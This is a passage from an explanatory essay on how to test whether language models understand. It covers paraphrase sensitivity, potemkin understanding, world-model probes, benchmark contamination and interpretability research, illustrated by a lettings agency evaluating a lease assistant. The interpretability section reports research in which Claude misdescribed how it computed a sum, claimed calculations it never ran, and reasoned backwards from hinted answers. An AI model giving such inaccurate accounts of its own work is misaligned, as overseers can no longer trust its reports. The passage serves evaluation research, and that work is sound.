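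To measure this, they ask for the same things many times in different words and split the variance of the answers into three shares that add up to 1. Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share that comes from changes in what the user wants. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share that comes from wording. Model uncertainty (MU) is the variation that remains when the model answers an identical prompt repeatedly. They combine the shares as follows:

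MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

The meaningful variability share (MVS) is the part of the explained variation that comes from intent. The intent comprehension index (ICI) is high only when both MVS and IS are high.

Suppose the agency asks its assistant how many days each of two repairs usually takes. The agency words each question in two ways and collects two answers to each wording.

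| Repair | Wording | Answers (days) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | First | 12, 16 | 14 |
| Dripping tap | Second | 16, 20 | 18 |
| Broken boiler | First | 4, 8 | 6 |
| Broken boiler | Second | 8, 12 | 10 |

The eight answers have a mean of 12 days and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 24. The tap answers average 16 and the boiler answers 8, each 4 days from the overall mean, so intent contributes 4² = 16 to the variance. Each wording's mean is 2 days from the mean for its repair, which contributes 2² = 4. Each answer is 2 days from the mean for its wording, which contributes another 4. IS is therefore 16/24, or about 0.67, while AS and MU are about 0.17 each. MVS is 16/20 = 0.80, and the index is 0.73. If the wording did not affect the averages and nothing else changed, the index would rise to 0.89.

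Kunievsky and Evans ran a far larger version on five models. Three were Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and two were Gemma models from Google, with 12 and 27 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions in each of five domains. Each question had twelve versions with different intents, such as how much energy an adult uses in an hour of walking, running or gardening. To get ten wordings of each question, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate it through two other languages and back into English. Two people checked a sample of the paraphrases and judged that 95% and 91% had kept their intent. The experiment produced about 1.77 million answers.

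Changes of intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variance in the two smaller Llama models' answers and roughly 50% in those of the other three models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as a Llama nearly six times its size. The smaller Llamas had higher MVS, but only because their answers changed little in response to anything, including wording.

The scores behind these averages vary widely between questions. On a question about waiting times, the largest Llama scored 0.80 on the index. The smallest Llama scored 0.06 when asked how many bicycles cross a bridge at various times, because 93% of the variance in its answers was unrelated to either the time or the wording. When the larger Gemma estimated how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events, 69% of the variance in its answers came from the wording. Some wordings mostly produced answers of around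 40 hours, and others often produced more than 100.

Sensitivity to wording can lead to unfair decisions. In a smaller experiment, Kunievsky and Evans had the models decide on loan applications, and some paraphrases of the bank's instructions shifted the largest Llama's decisions about the same applicant. They also warn that phrasing often varies with dialect and education. A tenant who writes in her second language could get a different notice period from her neighbour with an identical lease.

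The index does not measure whether answers are correct. If the assistant in the example had mixed up taps and boilers, it would still have scored 0.73. Kunievsky and Evans intend this and present the index as a complement to accuracy. They also use "intent" narrowly, to mean the spread of answers the user wants. Asking whether a fair coin will land heads has the same intent as asking whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, if both questions ask for a 1 or a 0. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers follow the request, but not that the model understands why somebody made it.

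### Defining a concept and using it

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said no when asked whether the word rhymed. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this potemkin understanding, after the façades of fake villages.

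Mancoridis and colleagues start from the question of why short exams work for people. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that classifies every relevant example as valid or invalid, and only one interpretation is correct. In principle there are endless wrong interpretations, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. So a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the misunderstandings that people have. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A model has potemkin understanding when it answers a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation.

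Their main test uses a definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could recognise examples of it, generate one that met given constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The potemkin rate is how often models failed these tasks after defining the concept correctly.

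| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 (Sonnet) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 (Flash) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates in the first column so that 1 stands for chance, since guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classifications right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The figures for the generating and editing tasks are not doubled, and the models failed at about 40% of them.

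These rates are high for models that had just given correct definitions, but it is less clear that they show a misunderstanding no human could have, because the study did not test a matched group of people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of errors that they judge nobody who understood the concept would make. A definition is also a doubtful keystone for people, since pupils can learn one by heart. The researchers anticipated this objection and simulated stricter keystones, which also required correct classifications. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right.

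The framework also leaves little room for the distinction between competence and performance, because it treats a wrong answer as a sign of a wrong interpretation. Someone who knows what a sonnet is may still miscount the syllables in a line. Similarly, GPT-4o could tell that its own word didn't rhyme, so it may have had the concept of rhyme but lacked the skill to write in rhyme. The difference wouldn't matter to a user who only wanted a finished poem, but it would matter to a developer deciding how to fix the problem. Having the model check its work could correct a lapse of skill, but a model with the wrong concept would miss the same mistakes when checking.

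Mancoridis and colleagues tested how consistent models are. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 0.03. In another procedure, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded those answers. Here o3-mini did no better than most, with a rate of 0.66 against an overall 0.62, again on a scale where 1 is chance. Reasoning seems to have fixed only the first kind of inconsistency.

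All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates and the intent scores for the Llama and Gemma models are a poor guide to how often a model on sale in late 2026 would fail. The methods are still useful because a buyer can repeat them. An agency could ask its assistant to define a break clause (which lets one side end the lease early), then to find the break clauses in twenty leases and draft one.

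### Taxi routes without a street map

A model can also use its concepts well in familiar conditions without a coherent picture of what it is dealing with. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes (the shortest after slightly altering the street lengths), and a third from random walks through the streets.

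The models did extremely well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data.

But predicting legal moves can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

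Their own tests resemble the two conditions for intent. In the compression test, a model should allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. In the distinction test, it should allow different continuations after routes that lead to different situations. A true street map scores 1 on both. On compression, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on noisy routes 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

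To see whether this matters to a passenger, they added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of drives that were still valid from start to finish.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
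| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of drives. The first model's success rate fell by almost a third, so it apparently got lost on most of the drives where anything unexpected happened.

The model in the third row, trained on random walks, failed the compression test about half the time, and its implied map was nonsense, yet it coped with a detour at every second turn. The incoherent map did little harm to a model that had practised recovering from odd positions. A poor coherence score alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a system. It is a sign of what might go wrong, and a test under realistic disruptions is needed to find out whether it does.

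Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21.

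### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained Kepler's patterns and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

They simulated planets moving round suns and trained a transformer to predict the positions. It did this accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

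F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. A learner that already worked in Newton's terms should need only a few examples to get the forces right. The transformer got them badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit its predictions, they found one that bore no resemblance to Newton's, and they found different formulas for different slices of the data.

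The general method is to study a model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the examples fit several rules. For a board game, researchers create many small tasks in which each position is randomly labelled 0 or 1, train the model on a few examples of each task, and see how it labels the rest. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should get the same label. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the share of such pairs that do. Sequences that lead to different positions should often get different labels, and D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is the share of those pairs that do. A model that labelled everything 0 would score a perfect 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, so testers need both measures.

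On the board game Othello, models tended to group positions more by which moves were legal next than by where the pieces were. That is enough to predict legal moves, which they were trained to do, but it is less useful for other tasks that depend on where the pieces are. Models that scored better on these measures learned such new tasks better.

The orbit model was a specialised network trained only on coordinates, so the result doesn't directly apply to a language model trained on physics textbooks. The result also doesn't prove that the network contained no information about forces, which researchers can investigate by examining its internal states. But the model is a clear example of a system that passes the first of Thórisson and colleagues' tests, prediction, and can do little else with what it has learned.

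### Scores that are too high and too low

An agency that reads a supplier's test results has to consider whether the same assistant would do worse on other leases. One cause is contamination, which happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. If the assistant is right about 60% of new leases, but a quarter of the test leases were in its training data and it remembers all their answers, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against this by taking some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training ended. But keeping the test data separate does not make a test broad. Vafa and colleagues also kept their test journeys out of the training data, and the shortest-route model still looked excellent until they added detours.

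Overfitting can inflate a score even when no test question has leaked. A supplier might test twenty versions of an assistant on the same 100 leases and advertise the best result. If every version is really 90% accurate and they make their mistakes independently, the best score will typically be about 95%. The extra five points are luck, so the winning version would typically score about 90% on another 100 leases.

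Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If the agency pays its supplier according to the share of leases for which the assistant gives a date, the supplier has a reason to stop it from ever saying that a clause is ambiguous. This would raise the share but make the assistant worse. Keeping the test leases secret prevents contamination but doesn't remove this incentive, because the agency is still counting the wrong thing.

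Scores can also be too low. Kunievsky and Evans cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to punctuation, spacing and capital letters moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A tester who used the worst format would have greatly underestimated the model. Other trivial causes of low scores include a length limit that cuts off an answer before its conclusion, and a marking program that accepts "31 May" but rejects "the last day of May". A score may also depend on the software around the model.

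Whether such conditions are unfair depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer who wants to know what a model can do should try several prompts and give it whatever it needs to do its best. A tenant gets an answer to the question she typed, which may be hurried and misspelled, so competence that appears only after an expert rewrites the question doesn't help her. The agency may still be able to use that competence by having the software rewrite tenants' questions before passing them to the model.

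### Do exams for people work on machines?

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model's understanding if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. If models make other mistakes, they can pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues cite the high potemkin rates as evidence that models do make other mistakes.

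If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, we can expect it to get about 95% of the other questions from that exam right. But we can't infer from its score that it can do everything else we expect of a person who passes the exam.

The problem with human exams is mostly that people use a narrow test to support a broad claim. An agency can test its assistant on a random sample of the leases it handles, under the conditions in which tenants will use it, without assuming that the assistant makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. But the agency learns nothing about other tasks from this test. A supplier who says that the assistant "understands property law" because it passed a bar exam does need that assumption, and has to show how the assistant errs.

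Unfamiliar errors are also harder to catch when people check the work. A clerk who has trained junior staff knows where they tend to make mistakes and looks there. She is more likely to miss the mistakes of an assistant that handles the hard clauses well and then contradicts itself about an easy one. The agency can reduce this risk by collecting the assistant's mistakes during the trial and showing them to the clerk.

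### What to settle before the test

A test should start by defining a specific job, because a target like "understands leases" is too vague for any result to count as failing. For example, the system might have to report the last day on which the tenant can give notice, or say that the lease doesn't determine it.

The agency then needs to choose which leases to use in the test. A random sample from last year's files will represent ordinary work, but it may contain hardly any of the unusual clauses that are difficult for language models, so the agency should collect some of those separately. It should also not share the test leases with the supplier.

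For each lease, the agency should prepare two kinds of variation. One kind leaves the right answer unchanged, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or a different landlord's name. The other changes the right answer, for instance by replacing 60 days with 90 or adding the word "not". The assistant's answer should stay the same for the first kind and change to the new correct date for the second. The intent comprehension index ignores correctness, so this test checks that the new date is right as well as that the answer changed.

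Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the assistant reports a deadline that is too early, the tenant posts her letter sooner than she had to. If it reports one that is too late, she may owe another month's rent. The agency should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat whatever errors the assistant made as minor.

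These costs determine how accurate an unchecked assistant has to be, which at the prices used earlier is slightly more than 98%. To be 95% confident that accuracy is above 98%, the agency would have to test 149 leases without a mistake, or 236 with only one. If a tenth of the leases have unusual clauses, a sample of 149 will contain about 15 of them. Even if the assistant got all 15 right, its true accuracy on unusual leases could still be as low as 82%.

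## What does looking inside a model add?

Many mechanisms could produce a perfect score on 149 leases. The assistant might work out each date from the clause, or it might recognise the usual types of lease and supply the date that normally goes with each type. Both methods would pass a trial on ordinary leases, but the second would fail on a lease that only looks ordinary. Even someone who cares only about usefulness therefore shares Sloman's reason for looking at the mechanism, which is that doing so may help to predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried.

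*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) describes how a small transformer adds five-digit numbers, and shows that it fails on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where the 1 carried from the units runs through all four other columns. If the digits are random, the units produce a carry 45% of the time and the digits in each other column have a 10% chance of adding up to 9, so such a sum comes up about once in 22,000. A tester who tried 1,000 random sums would have less than a 5% chance of finding one, while someone who knew how the network handles carries could directly test sums with long chains of carries.

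This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. When a network processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, then change those patterns to see how the output changes.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort the findings into three tiers. The two philosophers, who also wrote *Why We Care About Understanding*, assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. In conceptual understanding, a model has one internal representation for the many forms in which a thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects such representations into facts and keeps them up to date. In principled understanding, it replaces a list of facts with a rule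 that generates them. The main experiments behind the tiers date from 2023 and 2024 and used small networks or a version of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced. They show what such networks can develop, but they don't describe the models on sale today.

### One bridge, many descriptions

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. They searched for features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (roughly, weightings of all the layer's activations), rather than single neurons, because a layer appears to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. To separate the overlapping features, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, and penalised it unless nearly all the units were off at any one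 time. They then worked out what each unit stood for by looking at the inputs that activated it most.

One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named the bridge, described it, mentioned it in another language or showed a picture of it. The unit could have been responding to bridges in general or to famous landmarks, so the researchers also checked what else activated it. Similar bridges activated it only weakly.

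They then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answered that it was an AI and had none, but now it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and cables. It also steered conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

The experiment shows that the feature affects what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength, when Claude correctly answers a question about San Francisco, because ordinary use never drives a feature to ten times its maximum. Beckmann and Queloz accept that influencing the output is not enough, and that the model must also use the representation in a way that helps explain its successes.

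If a contract assistant had an internal feature that responded to notice clauses regardless of their wording, a buyer would have some reason to expect the assistant to recognize clauses worded differently from those in the trial. She still wouldn't know whether it calculates the right date after finding a clause.

### A board the model never saw

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Each move in Othello flips the opposing discs it traps, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the current position. Yet the model's moves were almost always legal. This was true even when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and then tested the model on those games.

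To find out how it did this, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as the state of one square, from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the fact holds. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but more complex probes got the error rate down to 1.7%.

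This left room for doubt, because a complex probe might compute the position from traces of the moves. Nanda and colleagues resolved most of that doubt later that year. They looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and found that linear probes could read the board almost perfectly. The model apparently stored the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

Both teams also changed the stored board. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that a square appeared to hold a disc of the other colour, without changing the list of moves, and the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Freeborn notes that this worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. A model that relied only on which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to respond this way.

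The stored board helps explain why the model coped with openings it had never seen, since a move's legality depends on where the discs are now, however they got there. Similarly, an assistant that keeps track of a lease's current terms should handle an unfamiliar series of amendments better than one that relies on phrases it has seen together. Beckmann and Queloz report that Yuan and Søgaard found similar boards in larger and more recent language models in 2025, but warn against generalizing too far from this result, since Othello has only 64 squares, each with three possible states, and players can see the whole board.

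### From a list of sums to a rule

Nanda and colleagues also studied modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. They used a modulus of 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of sudden improvement grokking.

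The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. For a number *a*, the angle is

θ*ₐ* = 2π*ka* / 113

where *k* is a whole number that determines how fast the angle goes round the circle. To add two angles, the network used the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b*) = cos θ*ₐ* cos θ*_b* − sin θ*ₐ* sin θ*_b*

sin(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b*) = sin θ*ₐ* cos θ*_b* + cos θ*ₐ* sin θ*_b*

The model then gave each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b* − θ*_c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right remainder. It never had to subtract 113, because going past a full circle brings the angle back to the start.

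One circle isn't precise enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. For 55 + 71 with *k* = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. With *k* = 28, say, 14 scores only 0.01, but 17 scores 0.998. The network combined five values of *k*, and only the right answer scored well on all of them.

The researchers repeatedly paused the training to run two ablations. In one, they disabled the parts of the network that did the trigonometry, to see how well it did from memory alone. In the other, they disabled everything else. The trigonometric circuit had formed well before the test score jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, because keeping them increased a penalty that the researchers had placed on large weights. So for a while the network contained a general rule that a tester could not have detected from its score on unseen sums. The tester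 would have been right that the network couldn't yet do those sums, but someone who looked inside would have had a better idea of what further training would do.

Freeborn ran a similar experiment, training a network on 60% of the pairs, and got the same late jump. He notes that without the penalty such a network never gets beyond memorising. Two networks could therefore both get every training sum right and differ completely on the rest. This is the clearest case of the mechanism determining which untried cases will succeed. However, a tester could simply check all 12,769 sums. Looking inside is more valuable when nobody could try every case, but the systems where this is true are also the hardest to interpret.

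Larger models may use related methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. The helix affects the result when the models add, and the researchers propose that the models add by combining positions on it, much as the small network combined angles. Freeborn cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues (2025) that instead found a collection of rough heuristics rather than memorised answers or a true general rule, though both studies could be partly right.

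### Shortcuts beside the rules

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms". Even Othello-GPT, which represents the board internally, uses some simpler heuristics. Some of its neurons track how far the game has gone and raise the probability of moves that are common at that stage, such as moves to the edge.

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate some of the mechanisms. They compared weights that matter across many inputs with weights that matter only for a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a passage in front of it. This distinction matters to a lettings agency, which wants answers from the lease it supplies rather than from leases in the training data. Repeating the trial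 without the second kind of weights might indicate how much the assistant had been relying on memory, though the separation is unlikely to be clean.

A model can have a mechanism that follows the right rule without that mechanism determining its answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that followed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, often overrode it. The model readily accepted that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It was less likely to accept the equally valid conclusion that all apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

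Something similar could explain why Arbel and Hoffman's models did so much worse when a contract departed from the usual terms, although those models had to guess a hidden clause rather than read one. Suppose the contract assistant can see a lease's odd notice clause but still gives the wrong date. It may have misread the clause, or it may have read it correctly but applied the usual rule anyway. The two failures look the same from outside but need different remedies. A clearer scan of the lease might fix the first but wouldn't fix the second.

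Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts, but they think people are distinctively able to notice when a shortcut is failing and override it with a principle. On their account, language models have only scattered beginnings of this control, so finding a good circuit in a model is less reassuring than finding that a colleague has grasped the principle.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

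Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model ran several calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and another worked out the last digit exactly. Combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

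Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do them without such help. Claude's answer correctly explained why 36 + 59 is 95 but misdescribed how it had worked that out. An examiner who asks for an explanation needs to decide whether she wants to know why the answer is right or how the model found it. Thórisson and colleagues' explanation test concerns why the answer is right. Claude's reply is reasonable evidence that it can describe written addition.

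The reply is poor evidence about which other sums Claude will get right. If Claude carried, we would expect it to add longer numbers the same way, column by column, but a method that combines an estimate with a last digit may fail on quite different sums. The explanation and the skill didn't have a common source here, though they usually do in Queloz and Beckmann's mechanic. Rapaport could only suspect this when he questioned ChatGPT's reason for its choice of pronouns, whereas the Anthropic researchers could compare the model's explanation with at least part of its computation.

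Some self-explanations match what happens inside the model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in steps, the researchers found an internal feature for the step it claimed to be taking, computing the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer. The written steps can look equally convincing in all three cases.

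A lettings agency should therefore not treat the assistant's account of its reasoning as a record of that reasoning. The agency can still ask for reasons a clerk can check, such as the clause and arithmetic that support each date, even if the assistant reached the date another way.

### Predicting where a model will make things up

Another finding from the same research is more directly useful to a tester. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, on by default, that makes it decline to answer. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known names switches the circuit off and Claude answers. When asked about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", Claude replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

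The same thing sometimes happens without any interference, when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The feature can still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes something up. On this account, a model is more likely to invent facts about people whose names are half-familiar than about people it has never heard of. By analogy, an agency could ask its assistant about a well-known standard form of lease without supplying the text. The test would check whether the assistant invents terms for that lease but says it doesn't know the terms of an obscure one. The test would be easy to run, though the analogy may fail because a lease isn't a person.

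### Real but fractured understanding

Freeborn sets an explicit standard for internal evidence. A system must have an adequate internal model with stable links to its target (for Othello-GPT, the convention that each symbol stands for a square). The model must also track the property in question without merely memorising cases, and the system itself must be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

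He gives two ways to check for memorising. One resembles the agency's test with paraphrased leases. The other concerns compression. Let *D* be the data, *H* a hypothesis about them and L the length of the shortest description in bits. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*)

which says that the rule plus whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than the bare list. The full table of sums modulo 113, for example, takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits in a sentence. The quantity is awkward to apply to a trained network, which can easily have more adjustable numbers than the table has entries. What has to be short is a description of what the network does, and finding one is difficult.

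Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is typically "fractured". They have a patchwork of regularities, each reliable in its own area, instead of a few principles that cover everything. He thinks this results from how they are trained. Large networks can fit their data in many ways, small step-by-step improvements tend to reach a patchwork first, and once the errors are few, nothing pushes the network to reorganise. The penalty on large weights provided such a push for modular addition.

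How the designers set up the problem can also make a difference. Freeborn fitted two systems to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned directly how the planet's position in the sky changes with time, and contained nothing corresponding to an orbit. The second had to describe the data using an ellipse around the Sun. It arrived at a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) of 0.096, compared with modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn concedes that much of the credit for the second system's results belongs to whoever built in the ellipse.

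Fracturing affects how far a test result generalizes. Freeborn borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's idea of a "monstrous" theory, in which evidence for one part is no evidence for the rest. The agency can't tell from the score whether its assistant is fractured in this way. If the assistant uses a single procedure for every notice clause, each correct date is some evidence about all the others, including those from unusual clauses. If it uses separate procedures for different kinds of lease, success on a hundred standard leases may be almost no evidence about a lease with a break clause.

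### How internal evidence can mislead

A probe may find information that the model never uses. Freeborn separates two claims that people easily confuse: that researchers can decode something from the activations, and that the model's behaviour depends on it. Probes support the first, and only interventions such as flipping a disc support the second. Beckmann and Queloz draw a comparison with a climate model. An expert could recover the jet streams from its output, but no variable in the model represents them, and few people would say that it understands jet streams.

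Interventions are therefore the stronger evidence. When Claude answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, it appears to go through an intermediate step, "Texas". When Anthropic replaced that step with "California", the answer changed to Sacramento. This is hard to explain if Claude had stored the answer to the whole question. But even a successful intervention shows only that one part of the model can change the answer, and other parts may also contribute to it.

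The tools for looking inside a model also have faults. Sparse autoencoders can split one concept across several units or pick up statistical artefacts, and researchers can mislabel a unit after looking at too few examples. Beckmann and Queloz found that Othello-GPT's representations of neighbouring squares lay close together, as if on a grid. Part of this pattern may come from the probing method, because Li and colleagues had seen a weaker version of it in a comparison that didn't involve the trained model. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. It said a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, far fewer than the thousands a lease can contain.

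Finally, a model may have a correct representation and not use it. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last moves of a game. They suggested that simple heuristics are good enough once few squares are left. Examining only the middle of games would therefore lead someone to overestimate how consistently the model uses it. The Othello models in Vafa and colleagues' study learned new tasks as if positions with the same legal moves were alike. These results also suggest that information can be present in a model without being available for every purpose.

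### Does this replace the question or answer it?

Internal evidence is compatible with the modest version of the replacement thesis, which sets aside the question of real understanding, because it is one more way to find out what a system will do. If research showed that some internal feature would never affect the assistant's answers, a tenant could ignore that feature.

Modular addition shows where Freeborn differs from someone who sets aside the question of whether a machine understands. One network could memorise all 12,769 sums while another computes them. Both would give the same answer to every question, so they would be equally useful to anyone who wants the sums. On Freeborn's account, only the second understands modular addition. The first, like Block's table machine, is a counterexample to the view that understanding is the same as outward ability, but unlike Block's machine it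 would fit on a phone. Someone who sets the question aside can accept Freeborn's verdict and still use either network.

The two approaches seldom recommend different things in practice, because in most jobs nobody can list all the cases. In those jobs, the best reason to want a system with a compact internal model is that it is more likely to handle unforeseen cases. Internal evidence does make it harder to dismiss the question of whether a model understands as empty, because it gives people who disagree something definite to look for. Beckmann and Queloz propose replacing this yes-or-no question with questions about which kinds of understanding a model has and where each fails. Someone who thinks the word "understanding" has no settled meaning can still object that Beckmann and Queloz chose the kinds, but whether Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board is a question of fact,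 whatever we call it.

Even with a complete description of the circuit the assistant uses to read notice clauses, the agency would not know how often tenants bring in leases that trigger one of its shortcuts. It would still need a trial to find out whether the assistant is right more than 98% of the time. An agency that can't inspect the model itself can ask its supplier what researchers have found in similar models and use the answer to build test cases, such as clauses that are clear but that no sensible landlord would write.

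## What counts as evidence when the system has many components?

The contract assistant that the lettings agency is buying combines a language model with a search tool that finds the relevant clauses and a checker that compares each date with its clause. When the assistant gets a date right, it isn't obvious which part was responsible. A supplier may cite the combination's success as evidence that "the model" understands leases. A sceptic may cite the model's poor results without its search tool as evidence that the combination doesn't understand them. Both use evidence about one system to support a claim about another.

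### Four levels

Chen and colleagues sort the possible systems into four levels. A base system is a general technique or type of network, such as the transformer. A trained system is a particular result of training, with its numbers frozen. An embedded system is a trained system with access to something that can change while it runs, such as a search engine or a person's prompts. A distributed system is the whole ensemble, and its understanding need not be in any one member. Chen and colleagues illustrate each level with a question about machines and a similar one about people:

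| Level | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Do large language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a particular language institute understand English? |
| Embedded | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it through the steps? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
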